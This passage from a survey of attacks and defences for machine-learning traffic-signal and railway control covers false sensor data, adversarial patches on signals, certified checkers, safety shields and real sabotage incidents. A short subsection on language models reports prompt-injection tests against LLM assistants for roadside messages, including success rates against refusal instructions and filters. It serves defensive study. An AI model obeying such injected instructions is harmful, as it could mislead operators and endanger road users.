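| Jinan, half the sensors lost | 428 s | 699 s | 539 s | 649 s |
| Hangzhou, half the sensors lost | 496 s | 868 s | 825 s | 395 s |
| Hangzhou, false data that changes the chosen phase | 496 s | 314 s | 318 s | 331 s |

The figures are average travel times under one learned controller for the Jinan rows and another for the Hangzhou rows. In the second row, a fixed signal plan would have given much shorter travel times than the learned controller did with repaired data. In the last row, repairing the false data made journeys slightly longer than leaving it alone.

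The method needs a separate detector to decide when data is suspicious. The experiments left that detector out and repaired the attacked data directly, so the results do not account for the detector's errors. A football crowd or a closed bridge can produce real queues that a model trained on ordinary days would classify as implausible, and repairing those readings could hide traffic that needs a green light.

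Li, Liu and colleagues call some of their attacks adaptive because the attacker can query the controller, but this attacker does not search for false data that the repair model would fail to correct. Their threat model also excludes tampered training data, even though the repair model is also learned and is therefore another target for poisoning.

The hardware test is unusually practical for this field. Four roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller ran together for just over nine hours, and the system produced a decision in 99.79 per cent of cycles. The commercial controller kept enforcing the phases and time limits. Repair and control together would take about 38 milliseconds of each one-second interval. However, the team timed the repair model separately, so the nine-hour run mainly demonstrates the connections around that model, and it did not test the system under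 attack on a live street.

#### Training for bad data

Training can also expose a controller to bad data. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated sensors that failed in bursts. In one scenario, a working sensor had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each step and a failed one had a 0.5 per cent chance of recovering, so each sensor was out of action about a sixth of the time. Controllers trained without such failures became very unreliable, sometimes after small changes to their inputs, but those trained with them learned to cope.

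The benefit may not carry over to an attack, because in at least one of the scenarios a failed sensor reported zero vehicles, whereas the Cologne attacker adds vehicles. *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold* proposes training against deliberately altered data to improve the controller's worst results while altering as few training samples as possible. Its abstract reports the effect of the attack but not of this defence. Unlike a mathematical proof of robustness, such training gives no guarantee about false data it did not include.

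Coordination between junctions might also limit the damage. Li, Niu and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation*, compared jointly trained controllers with the conventional planner from I-SIG. The learned controllers reduced total delay by up to 44 per cent in normal traffic and up to 64 per cent under a congestion attack. This study comes closer than the others to directly comparing learned and conventional control under attack. But the conventional planner treats each junction separately, and Chen and colleagues had already shown that it was vulnerable to congestion attacks. The learned controllers might do worse against false data designed to target them.

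#### Sharing rewards only with neighbours

In their Hennepin County simulation, Stern and Kiani first used a global reward that combined the results of all the controllers, but distant junctions added noise that made learning inefficient. They replaced it with a reward that combines each controller's own result with those of its immediate neighbours, and the number of stopped vehicles fell, especially in dense traffic.

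They present this as a way to overcome the vulnerability to false data, but the evidence is thin. The result is a curve for one noise setting, 0.11, while their attacks added an average of one to five vehicles. If both numbers measure the same thing, the noise in the test was about a ninth the size of the mildest attack. The change mainly seems to improve learning, and it does not check for false counts at the controller's own junction.

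#### Falling back to fixed timing

A fixed plan is immune to false reports, but whether switching to one helps depends on the plan and the attack. In the first Jinan data set, one undefended learned controller did worse than the fixed plan in six of the eight attack settings that Li, Liu and colleagues tried. Switching would have made matters worse at Cologne, where drivers waited longer under the fixed plan than during the strongest realistic attack.

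An attacker who knew of such a fallback at Cologne could therefore cause more delay by setting off the alarm than by sending the most damaging realistic reports. A better fixed plan would reduce this problem, so cities that rely on a fallback have good reason to keep their fixed plans up to date.

Vehicle-actuated control is probably a better fallback than a fixed plan where the junction has working wire loops that the attacker cannot reach. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a learned controller with well-tuned actuated control at one junction and found 11 to 31 per cent less delay, depending on the movement. Returning to actuated control there would increase delay by 12 to 45 per cent, whereas the fixed plan at Cologne multiplied the average wait by seven. The study left bad data and sensor failures to future work.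 The attack studies used fixed plans as a baseline and ran them from start to finish, so they do not measure how long switching to the fallback would take or how quickly the queues would clear afterwards.

### Language models

*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed large language models as signal controllers, but no published study appears to have tested the security of a language model that chooses signal phases or dispatches trains. The closest work is by Dewangan and Msahli, whose models summarise roadside messages and assist operators, outside any safety-critical control loop. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

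In the first round of tests, every direct attempt succeeded against unprotected models, and about 96 per cent still succeeded when the model had a standing instruction to refuse unsafe actions. The complete set of filters and checks let through none of 500 later attacks, including those spread over two messages. The size of that improvement is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. One passage gives a failure rate of only 0.6 per cent for unprotected models in the later trials, while another gives a reduction of 34.1 percentage points on the same benchmark. The attacks assume correctly signed messages, so vehicle credentials would not have stopped them.

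## Experiments on train rescheduling and on machines that read railway signals

Researchers have attacked machine-learning controllers for road signals in simulation many times, but have done hardly any similar work on railways. The published rail experiments measure how well software reorders trains or recognises signals when nobody is attacking it.

### The rescheduling problem

The vehicle rescheduling problem is the task of choosing new routes and times after a breakdown or delay. According to *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022), it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The same is true of finding the road signals where tampering would do the most harm.

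Much of the research on learned dispatching uses Flatland, a simulator that *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent, 2020) introduced to make experiments faster. It reduces a railway to a grid of cells containing track, switches and stations. Each train has a starting point, a destination and a speed, and random breakdowns delay trains.

Trains in Flatland can end up in a deadlock, in which two or more trains cannot move because each has another in its way. Suppose a single-track line has a station with two tracks where trains can pass. Eastbound trains stand on both tracks, and a westbound train arrives along the single track from the east. It cannot enter the station, and neither eastbound train can leave.

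An interlocking would not normally prevent this deadlock, because every request was safe when the dispatcher made it. Each train moved onto track that was empty at the time. Whoever plans the order of trains has to avoid deadlocks. On a real line, one of the three trains would have to reverse to clear this one.

### A learned dispatcher in two parts

Most earlier learned systems for Flatland used one decision rule for everything a train does. Castagna and colleagues found that few of the decisions used to train such a rule are about when a train should set off. A train in Flatland departs only once, using the same "forward" action that moves it along the track, and fewer than 15 per cent of forward actions were departures. But a badly timed departure can block many other trains.

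The system that Castagna and colleagues published in May 2026 has separate neural networks for dispatching and routing. The dispatching network chooses between "dispatch" and "wait" for each train that has not yet set off. Its inputs include the number of trains, how full the rail network is, the time left, and how far the train's two shortest paths overlap with the planned paths of trains already running. The routing network takes over once the train is on the track. At each switch, it can keep to the planned path, deviate or stop the train. They call the design semi-hierarchical because dispatching always comes first and the system never returns to it for the same train.

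A search program tried out sequences of moves in the simulator, and the networks learned to imitate the moves of trains that had reached their destinations.

The tests ranged from 7 trains to 80, with 50 random runs at each of five levels. Two of the rival methods came from operations research, which uses mathematical optimisation and hand-written planning rules. One, the winner of the 2020 Flatland competition, plans collision-free paths for the trains one after another in order of priority. The other keeps trains on fixed paths and holds them back when there is a risk of deadlock.

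With 7 or 10 trains, the competition winner brought the most trains to their destinations, and the learned dispatcher was too cautious. The learned dispatcher did better in heavier traffic. In the hardest test, about half of the 80 trains arrived, and on average no more than four were in deadlock. Many of the remaining trains never set off because they had waited until too little time was left for the journey. Castagna and colleagues report that their dispatcher nearly doubled arrivals compared with simple planning rules and single-network learning.

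The comparison supports the two-part design in very dense traffic, but it does not show that learning beats the best planning methods on an ordinary timetable. Every train ran at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the track at once, compared with about 46 at mixed speeds. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that the extra congestion substantially reduced the performance of the competition winner and the main learned rival, which had both been designed for mixed speeds. The system is also designed mainly to get trains to their destinations without deadlock, with punctuality as a secondary goal, although punctuality is a main concern for most passengers.

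### Trains that negotiate with one another

In *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (January 2026), Naldini, Oddi and colleagues used a more realistic simulator and no machine learning. Simulated trains negotiated their own routes and order on a 60-kilometre line between Segrate and Ospitaletto in northern Italy.

Each train identifies its neighbours, meaning the trains that might need the same section of track within 15 minutes. It then uses conventional optimisation to draw up possible plans for itself and its neighbours. The trains exchange these plans, check which ones are compatible, and switch between them until all neighbours agree. The control centre then merges the chosen plans and repairs any remaining conflicts. It had to make repairs in only 3.5 per cent of cases.

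The tests covered 35 disrupted scenarios with 93 trains each, on a timetable that Naldini and colleagues had compressed to fit a full day's traffic into seven hours. Negotiation reduced total delay by about 28 per cent on average compared with letting the first train able to pass go first. Compared with two central optimisation programs given three minutes per decision, it reduced delay by 4 and 2 per cent. The gain came mainly from splitting the problem into smaller parts, since a central program given an hour per decision did about as well as negotiation.

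Naldini and colleagues argue that learned methods appeal less to railways because they are opaque and cannot guarantee a workable plan. Their own system avoids both objections, and its final check at the control centre could also be applied to a learned planner's output. Such a check can detect conflicting plans, but not whether they were based on false information.

### What false delays and positions could do

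No published study appears to have attacked a learned rescheduling model. Castagna and colleagues assumed perfect communication and explicitly excluded hostile messages. Naldini and colleagues varied the trains' delays but did not include a train that sent false information.

A small example timetable shows what a false delay could do. An express reaches a junction at 10:00 and needs 7 minutes for the shared line beyond it. A local train arrives at 10:03 and needs 12 minutes. Trains must stay 2 minutes apart. If the express goes first, neither train is delayed.

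If an attacker makes the express appear six minutes late, the dispatcher expects it at 10:06 and compares two options. Holding the local until the express has passed would delay the local by five minutes. Sending the local first would delay the express by only four more minutes, so the dispatcher chooses that. But the express actually arrives at 10:00 and has to wait. The local leaves the shared line at 10:15 and the express at 10:17, ten minutes later than the 10:07 departure it would have had without the attack.

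The interlocking would not detect the attack, because the two trains never conflict. The attack does not depend on machine learning, since a perfect conventional optimiser would make the same choice from the same data. The dispatching system could detect the error by comparing the report with the track circuits, which would register a train at the junction at 10:00, three minutes before the local arrived. If an attacker could swap the identities of two trains in the traffic management system, the attack would be harder to detect this way, because a track circuit registers only that a section is occupied, not which train is there.

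False train positions could cause the deadlock at the passing station. Suppose the data shows the westbound train still waiting at the next station when it has already left. The system predicts that the first eastbound train will leave soon, so it sends a second one onto the other track. When it then requests a route for the first train, the interlocking rejects the request because the westbound train is on the line ahead. This prevents a collision but leaves the trains deadlocked.

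An attacker might also invent trains. The dispatching network that Castagna and colleagues trained receives the planned paths of active trains, so invented trains with overlapping paths could keep real ones waiting, much as fake cars kept a signal green at Cologne. This would probably be harder on a railway, because an operator knows which trains should be running and an invented train would not occupy any track.

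Negotiation between trains gives an attacker a different way to interfere. If a connected group of trains fails to agree, the control centre keeps their previous plans. At busy times, nearly all the trains in the Italian simulation belonged to one group, so a single train that rejected every compatible plan could stop most of the area from adapting to a disruption. The train would have to keep doing this, because the system starts again every five minutes.

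A company could also exaggerate the cost of delays to its own trains. The simulations suggest it would gain little, since trains with higher delay costs went first in 46 per cent of likely conflicts and trains with lower costs in 49 per cent. However, all the costs were between 15 and 40 on the same scale, so the result is weak evidence about a company that claimed 1,000.

### Why reading a signal is a safety task

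On a line without full train protection, a camera system that replaces the driver must detect red signals and stop the train. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) describes a British requirement that drivers be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before they pass it. At 125 miles per hour, a train travels 220 to 440 metres in that time.

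A train cannot stop in that distance. At 125 miles per hour, a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs more than two kilometres to stop, so drivers rely on yellow signals further back to warn them of a red. If software read a yellow as green, the train would not brake in time and would pass the red signal, even if the software read the red correctly, unless train protection intervened.

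H and colleagues tested a standard image detector, trained on a public set of German railway images, on pictures of green signals taken from 400 metres away. It produced no valid detections. A signal at that distance covers only a few pixels, and the training images were intended mainly for recognising tracks and obstacles. H and colleagues describe the test as a minimal check, so it shows that suitable data is scarce but does not establish a limit on what a purpose-built system could do.

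Shared tests for this work are only now appearing. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents the first set of standard tests for railway cameras and other sensors. It lists detecting signals and their colours among the problems automated trains must solve, but none of its five challenges is devoted to reading signals. *RailVQA* (2026) criticises earlier image collections for not linking what a camera detects to what the train should do. This link matters because a system that locates every signal in a picture can still act on one that belongs to the next track.

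### Adversarial examples on signals

No one appears to have published an experimental attack on a classifier of railway signals. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the danger with an attack on "signaling classification", but they took the example from a general survey of adversarial robustness and report no test of their own. The closest evidence comes from road traffic lights.

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested a network that sorted dashboard-camera images into red light, green light or no light. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90 per cent confidence. An attacker would need access to the image inside the vehicle's computer to change it this way, so the result shows the network's fragility more than a practical way to attack it from the roadside.

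An attacker can use printed patches without access to the computer. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed patches below traffic lights and made detectors report red lights as green. They demonstrated attacks with printed patches on a mobile traffic light in a laboratory and on fixed lights in a test area.

Railway signals differ from traffic lights in ways that could help defenders or attackers. Signals usually stand on fenced land, and staff might notice a strange panel below one. But trains approach a given signal along the same track every time, so an attacker would know the camera's path almost exactly and could design the patch for it. The path of a camera on a car is harder to predict because the car's position in its lane varies, and often the lane does too.

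Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend certified defences, which calculate how much an image can change before the answer could change. For an image x, a model f and a certified limit c,

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c

If the limit is too low, the system can hand over to a slower method or a person. The certificate covers small changes anywhere in the picture, but a patch changes a small area drastically. That may well exceed the limit, in which case the certificate doesn't apply.

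### KI-LOK and the formal model of a shunting yard

The most complete published work on safeguards for machines that read railway signs comes from KI-LOK, a German project that ran from April 2021 to September 2024. Its partners included Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and Hitachi Rail. One case study covered a locomotive that drives itself through a shunting yard, where railways sort and assemble trains. A camera system detects obstacles and signs, and a conventional steering system decides how far the locomotive may move.

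Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (test methods for AI-based components in railway operation), concluded that nobody can define correct obstacle detection mathematically, since there is no formula for "a person on the track" in terms of pixels. They therefore built a formal model of everything around the neural network and treated the network as a black box with only an output.

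The model of the shunting yard is written in B, a language based on logic and set theory that lets software check whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. It contains the yard's points, signals and obstacles, the locomotive's movements, and the steering rules. It represents the camera system only as possible events: detecting a sign correctly, reporting a wrong one, or missing one. Formal modelling has a good record on railways, and in earlier work on a specification for the European Train Control System, the university and Thales found more than 40 errors. But the safety proof for the shunting yard holds only if the camera system makes no mistakes.

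### Checking each sign a second time

Roßbach and Leuschel used certified control to try to reduce the camera system's mistakes. The neural network has to output evidence, called a certificate, for each detection, and a small conventional program checks it. Engineers can then test or verify the checker without proving anything about the network.

The work concerns three similar-looking shunting signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit the locomotive to proceed. All three contain two half-circles and differ only in the angle of these half-circles, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

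In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023), the certificate consists of the camera image, a box marking the sign and the name of the sign. The checker cuts out the marked area, turns it grey and traces the outlines in it. It looks for two separate shapes of similar size and angle, and accepts the detection if

|measured angle − expected angle| ≤ 18°

A stop sign that appears tilted by 10 degrees passes as Sh0. At 20 degrees it passes as neither Sh0 nor Sh1, since Sh1 requires a tilt of at least 27 degrees. Because of this gap, a moderately tilted sign is rejected rather than misidentified. Each check takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

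Too few real pictures of these signs were available, so the researchers distorted a few sign images and pasted them onto footage from train cabs. For the journal version, *Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025), they generated a new set of 45,472 images based on the project's own videos and tested three sizes of network.

| Network | Wrong detections, no checker | Wrong detections, checker | Correct detections, no checker | Correct detections, checker |
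|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The checker removed almost every wrong detection, but it also rejected 19 per cent of the correct ones for the two smaller networks and 9 per cent for the largest. According to the article, the share of signs found falls by only two to five percentage points. This does not fit the detection counts, which suggest a considerably larger loss.

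Roßbach and Leuschel point out that the checker cannot help with signs the network misses. A missed stop sign can be as dangerous as a false permission. In their 2023 test, the networks without the checker found only 52 to 61 per cent of the signs, many of them deliberately blurred or darkened.

The checker would probably also stop some attacks, although nobody has tested this. If a patch made the network report a stop sign as Sh1, the checker would reject the report because the half-circles would still be horizontal. If a patch hid the sign from the network, the checker would have no report to check. An attacker who put up a convincing false Sh1 sign or replaced the video would deceive both, because the checker examines the same image as the network.

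### Simulations with and without the shield

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Düsseldorf group connected the formal model, the real neural network and the real checker. At each step, the simulator picks a random video image that matches the locomotive's position and the state of the signals. The network processes the image and the model records the result. The locomotive then moves forward with a probability of 75 per cent; otherwise, something in the yard changes, such as a signal.

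The safety shield has a map of the signals and ignores detections where there is no signal. If the network detects nothing where a signal should be, the shield stops the locomotive. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of shield and checker. In one version, the checker did not check stop signs, so it could never reject a genuine one.

| Shield | Checker | Safe distance travelled (simulator units) | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections | Correct detections |
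|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | – |
| No | All except stop signs | 6.1 | 100% | 500 | – |
| No | All signs | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | No | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signs | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All signs | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

The 100 per cent in the first two rows is misleading, because a train that never moved would have scored the same. Near the start of every run, the network falsely detected a stop sign, so the locomotive stopped before it reached a real signal.

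The shield and the checker each solved that problem and let the locomotive travel much further. But even with the best setup, the shield without the checker, 17 per cent of runs ended in a dangerous situation. Gruteser and colleagues conclude that such situations remained likely and that a map of signal positions is not enough. They suspect that the cause was their imperfect network, which still missed some signs.

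Adding the full checker to the shield made the result worse, which surprised the researchers. With both in place, 37 per cent of runs became dangerous, about the same as with the checker alone. The researchers replayed individual runs and found the reason. A signal first shows permission and then changes back to stop. The network reads both correctly, but the checker wrongly rejects the second reading, so the steering system never receives the stop. The shield no longer applies at that point, and the locomotive passes the signal.

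Leaving stop signs out of the check almost restored the result of the shield alone. The difference between 80.4 and 82.8 per cent is small enough to arise by chance in 500 runs. A checker of this kind should therefore be strict about permission to proceed and lenient about orders to stop, because a false stop causes delay but, in a yard with no following traffic, seldom anything worse.

A stricter shield could require new permission at every step until the locomotive has passed the signal. This would close the gap but cause many needless stops. If the checker accepted each correct reading with an independent probability of 80%, a locomotive that needed five acceptances in a row would get them only about a third of the time.

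The absolute figures would probably not hold in a real yard. Something changes in a quarter of the simulated steps, so signals may return to stop in front of the locomotive more often than they would in practice. The random choice of images also gives the network a new chance to recognise the sign at each step, whereas a dirty sign, fog or an attacker's patch would affect every image during an approach. None of the runs included an attack.

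### Later work

The Düsseldorf group has since worked with others on a general method for evaluating AI components in autonomous railway systems. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) cites that work and a related project by Thierry Lecomte, who used formal methods to develop a safety controller for machine-learning outputs in vital railway systems. Both continue KI-LOK's approach of surrounding the neural network with components that engineers can verify.

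*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses the weakness that the KI-LOK simulations exposed. Its shield uses a set of possible states instead of the network's single best guess. The set contains the true state with a probability the designer chooses, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set for a railway signal contained both "stop" and "proceed", the train would have to stop. The published case study involves guiding aircraft along taxiways, so the shield's performance on railway signals is unknown.

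The designer would have to choose the probability carefully, because even at 99 per cent the set would omit the true state once in every hundred readings on average. The calculation also assumes that new images resemble those used to calibrate the system, and an attacker who puts a patch on a signal breaks that assumption.

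## Attacks and failures in signalling systems in service

People have attacked road signals and railways in service, but none of the well-documented cases involved a machine-learning controller. The attackers interfered with conventional equipment, and few seem to have needed much computing skill. Accidental failures are also useful evidence because they show how far one fault can spread and how long recovery takes.

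| Case | Equipment affected | What the safety system did | Harm | How well the cause is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, September 2026 | Track sections | Turned signals red | More than 44,000 journeys not made; one train hit an object | Sabotage is clear; the culprits are not |
| Germany, June 2026 | Train radio | Trains stopped | About two hours' standstill nationwide | Maintenance fault, according to the operator |
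| Catalonia, January 2026 | Control centre | Signals turned red | Thousands of passengers stranded | Open in the first reports |
| North-west Poland, August 2023 | Train radio | Trains made emergency stops | About 20 trains halted | Deliberate |
| Łódź, Poland, 2008 | Tram points | Did not keep the points locked | Four trams derailed; 12 people injured | Police caught a teenager |
| Los Angeles, 2006 | Signals at four junctions | No failure reported | Several days of disruption | Two city engineers pleaded guilty |
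| California, 2025, and Denver, 2026 | Recorded messages at pedestrian crossings | Not involved; the lamps worked normally | Loss of spoken guidance in Palo Alto | Unchanged passwords; culprits unknown |

### Metal on the Dutch tracks

On 15 September 2026, the day of the Dutch state opening of parliament, saboteurs put metal pipes and other objects on railway tracks in the centre and east of the country. In the Straits Times' *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage*, ProRail, which runs the infrastructure, explains that its systems register an item on the track as a train and turn the section's signals red. The metal had the same effect on the track circuits as a train's wheels and axles.

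Official counts of the incidents differ. ProRail initially reported about 30 places, while Metro's *Twee aanhoudingen voor spoorsabotage op Prinsjesdag* (2026) gives 35. A government letter to parliament, published by 1848.nl as *Verstoringen van het spoor 15 september 2026* (2026), mentions 35 to 40 reports since 5:45 that morning. At some sites, new material appeared after staff removed the first objects, which may explain why there were more reports than places.

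Staff had cleared the tracks by about 3 p.m. The train operator NS later estimated that 40 disruptions had prevented more than 44,000 passenger journeys, according to IamExpat's *Two arrested over Dutch rail sabotage that disrupted 44.000 journeys*. Cancellations and trains left in the wrong places also caused overcrowding over the following days.

Some danger remained despite the red signals. Near Steenwijk, a train hit one of the objects, though nobody was hurt. A signal may turn red only after a train has passed it, and a red signal does not remove the metal. Level crossings also malfunctioned. A false report of a train would normally close a crossing, and drivers who see no train coming may eventually go round the barriers.

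Investigators know much less about who did it. On 12 November, police arrested a man and a woman from Drenthe on suspicion of telling people at a meeting how to cause such disruptions. On 1 December they arrested a 56-year-old man from Deurne, and Blik op Nieuws' *Opnieuw verdachte (56) opgepakt in onderzoek naar spoorincidenten op Prinsjesdag* (2026) reports that they suspect him of direct involvement in the province of Noord-Brabant. Police released all three on the day of their arrest because the suspicion was too weak to justify longer detention, but they remain suspects. Darroch (2026) writes in *Third suspect arrested over nationwide railway sabotage campaign* that media reports based on chat messages blamed farmers' groups angry about plans to cut nitrogen pollution, but no group has claimed responsibility.

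The sabotage put false data into a computer without requiring access to one. A machine-learning dispatcher would have received dozens of false reports of occupied track. These would have been harder to dismiss than a false train entered in the traffic management system, because they came from the track circuits. If a supplier later retrained the model on that day's records without marking the false reports, the model might learn to predict trains where there had been none.

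Axle counters would probably have resisted this attack, because they do not depend on current through the rails. But they also have faults that block a line, and they cannot detect a broken rail. Replacing every track circuit because of one day's sabotage would be expensive and could remove a useful warning of broken rails. The Dutch government has since written to parliament about making the railway more resilient. Its letter, published on 1848.nl as *Weerbaar spoor & Militaire mobiliteit via spoor* (2026), describes deliberate disruption as something the country knew mainly from abroad until recently.

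### A failed radio and a failed control centre

Trains stopped across Germany late on 23 June 2026 after the railway's digital radio system failed. Drivers and signallers use this system, GSM-R, to speak to each other and to make emergency calls. finanzen.at's *WDH* (2026) reports the railway's explanation. During planned work, staff replaced a switch, a device that directs data within the network, and a software error followed. The error should have triggered an automatic fault message, but none appeared, so the radio system did not change over to the duplicate system.

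Staff had to rule out a cyberattack before switching to the backup by hand. The backup then worked, but the radio returned only at about half past midnight, roughly two hours after it had failed. Finding the fault took 90 minutes of that time, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Funkstörung bei der Bahn*. The railway has not separated the time spent on ordinary diagnosis from the time spent checking for an intruder. The check was sensible, since an attacker who had entered the main system might also have reached the backup, but it shows that having to rule out an attack can prolong an accidental failure.

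Many passengers spent the night at stations or looking for a hotel. Freight was disrupted for longer because freight trains run mainly at night, and about half were still stopped the next morning. The head of the freight operators' association expected the backlog to take days to clear.

There is no evidence that anyone attacked the German system. The explanation comes from the railway company itself, but it is specific and the company has acted on it. It has stopped replacing components until the manufacturer fixes the fault, and it will do maintenance only between midnight and 4 a.m., on whichever of the twin systems is not in use. The failure helps in judging how much an attack on one central component could stop, but not how easily an outsider could reach that component.

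The cause of the Catalan failure is less certain. At about 6:45 a.m. on 26 January 2026, shutdowns at the control centre of Adif, Spain's rail infrastructure manager, twice interrupted all commuter and regional trains within minutes. A spokesperson for the operator Renfe said all the signals had suddenly turned red. The Olive Press' *Travel chaos in Catalonia as ‘suspected cyber attack’ hobbles train network* (2026) reports that the transport minister called a cyberattack one hypothesis and said the government did not know the cause. Adif had not yet issued a statement. The minister's hypothesis, offered on the first morning, is weak evidence of an attack, although newspapers put it in their headlines.

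The harm caused by the control-centre shutdown is also easy to overstate, because the Catalan rail network was only just returning to normal when it happened. Trains had already stopped for two days the previous week, after a retaining wall collapsed onto a line and the resulting derailment killed a driver.

Dutch saboteurs and the Catalan computer failure both caused red signals. Passengers could not tell the two causes apart, and operators may not have been able to either in the first minutes. Fail-safe design makes this unavoidable, because many different faults lead to the same restrictive state. Operators need separate records of what happened before the signals changed, stored where an intruder into the control system cannot alter them.

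### False commands to trains and points

An attacker can also send a command instead of false information about the track. In August 2023, someone transmitted unauthorised stop signals over the railway radio in north-west Poland. The BBC reported that about 20 trains stopped and that services resumed within hours. The attacker had misused an emergency call that any train in range was supposed to obey. The railway could not simply make trains less likely to stop, because in a real emergency a driver may have only seconds to warn other drivers.

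American freight trains have a related weakness. A device on the last wagon receives radio commands from the locomotive, including one to apply the brakes from the rear. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in an advisory, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, that the protocol does not adequately verify who sent a command, so an attacker could make a train stop suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA knew of no public case of anyone exploiting the weakness. The Association of American Railroads was working on replacement equipment and protocols.

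An interlocking offers only limited protection here, because it can keep other trains away from one that has stopped but cannot control the brakes. A sudden stop is also more dangerous on a long freight train than on a tram, because the wagons push and pull on one another as they slow down, which in bad cases can derail some of them. The advisory's warning about brake failure is more serious still, although it describes a possible consequence rather than an observed accident.

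The Register reported in 2008 that a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, had used a home-made device to move tram points remotely. Four trams derailed, and one of the incidents injured twelve people. Tramways often use simpler equipment than an interlocking because drivers travel slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Driving this way gives little protection if the points move just ahead of the tram or underneath it.

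The Łódź attack is therefore an important exception to the argument that false inputs cause delay but not collisions, although it does not contradict that argument for a main line with a full interlocking. Before letting machine-learning software set tram routes, a city would need to check what locks the points, because its tramway may lack the protection of a main line.

### Road signals

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known field test of road signals. The researchers worked with a Michigan road agency that had linked nearly 100 junctions by radio. They found unencrypted connections, default usernames and passwords, and a controller that accepted commands it should have rejected. With the agency's agreement, they showed that they could change the lights on the working network.

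The conflict monitor prevented the most dangerous outcome, conflicting greens. It stored the permitted combinations of lights on a circuit board instead of in software, so commands sent over the network could not make it accept a conflicting combination. An attempt to display one would have put the junction into flashing red. The attackers could still have lengthened a red light, given themselves a series of greens, or deliberately triggered the monitor. The test covered only one agency's equipment, so it does not show that every monitor would have withstood such an attack. The protection that Ning and colleagues later tested failed.

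The Los Angeles Times reported that two city traffic engineers who already had access to the signals interfered with them at four important junctions during a labour dispute in 2006, and that the city needed about four days to restore normal operation. There were no reports of accidents. Both engineers later pleaded guilty. Since they worked with the signals every day, they could pick busy junctions from experience, without the kind of computer search that Laszka and colleagues ran. Signatures and encryption would have been little help, because the commands came from people who knew the system from their jobs.

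Priority systems for emergency vehicles have a different weakness. RTL Nieuws reported in October 2024 that the security researcher Alwin Peppels had found a way to imitate, from a considerable distance, the radio messages that Dutch ambulances, fire engines and buses use to request a green light. The government planned to replace the system by 2030, which leaves some junctions exposed for years after the disclosure.

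A false priority request is for a phase that the controller is allowed to give at any time, so the conflict monitor does not intervene. The attack resembles the fake queues at Cologne, but the request usually overrides the timing algorithm, so the attacker does not have to deceive it. Even a learned controller well defended against false vehicle counts would therefore lose control of the junction whenever an attacker faked an approaching ambulance, unless another system checked that the ambulance existed. Dispatch centres know where their ambulances are, so such a check is possible in principle, but a slow or unreliable one could delay a real ambulance.

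Pranksters broke into crosswalk equipment at real junctions in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, pedestrians who pressed the button at crossings in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City heard imitations of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. A similar prank in Seattle imitated Jeff Bezos. The Independent's *Hackers replaced Silicon Valley crosswalks messages with Elon Musk’s voice* cites a local newspaper's finding that the passwords had never been changed, although the manufacturer had advised changing them. The voices were apparently AI-generated, but the break-in did not depend on AI.

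Palo Alto found altered messages at 12 junctions and turned off the voice feature there. The signals kept working. For most people the messages were a harmless joke, but turning off the feature deprived pedestrians who are blind or have low vision of information they used to cross the road. A false announcement that it was safe to walk could have been much worse. A conflict monitor would not normally detect a wrong message from a loudspeaker.

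Denver had the same problem almost a year later, in March 2026. Colorado Politics' *Hacked crosswalks in Denver sound anti-Trump messages* reports that the city knew of two affected sites. The buttons were new, still covered and not yet meant for use, but they had recently been connected to power and still had a default password that was easy to find online. The city later changed the password. Its staff may well have intended to do so before opening the crossings, in which case the mistake was connecting the power before changing the password.

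### How much difference AI makes to an attacker

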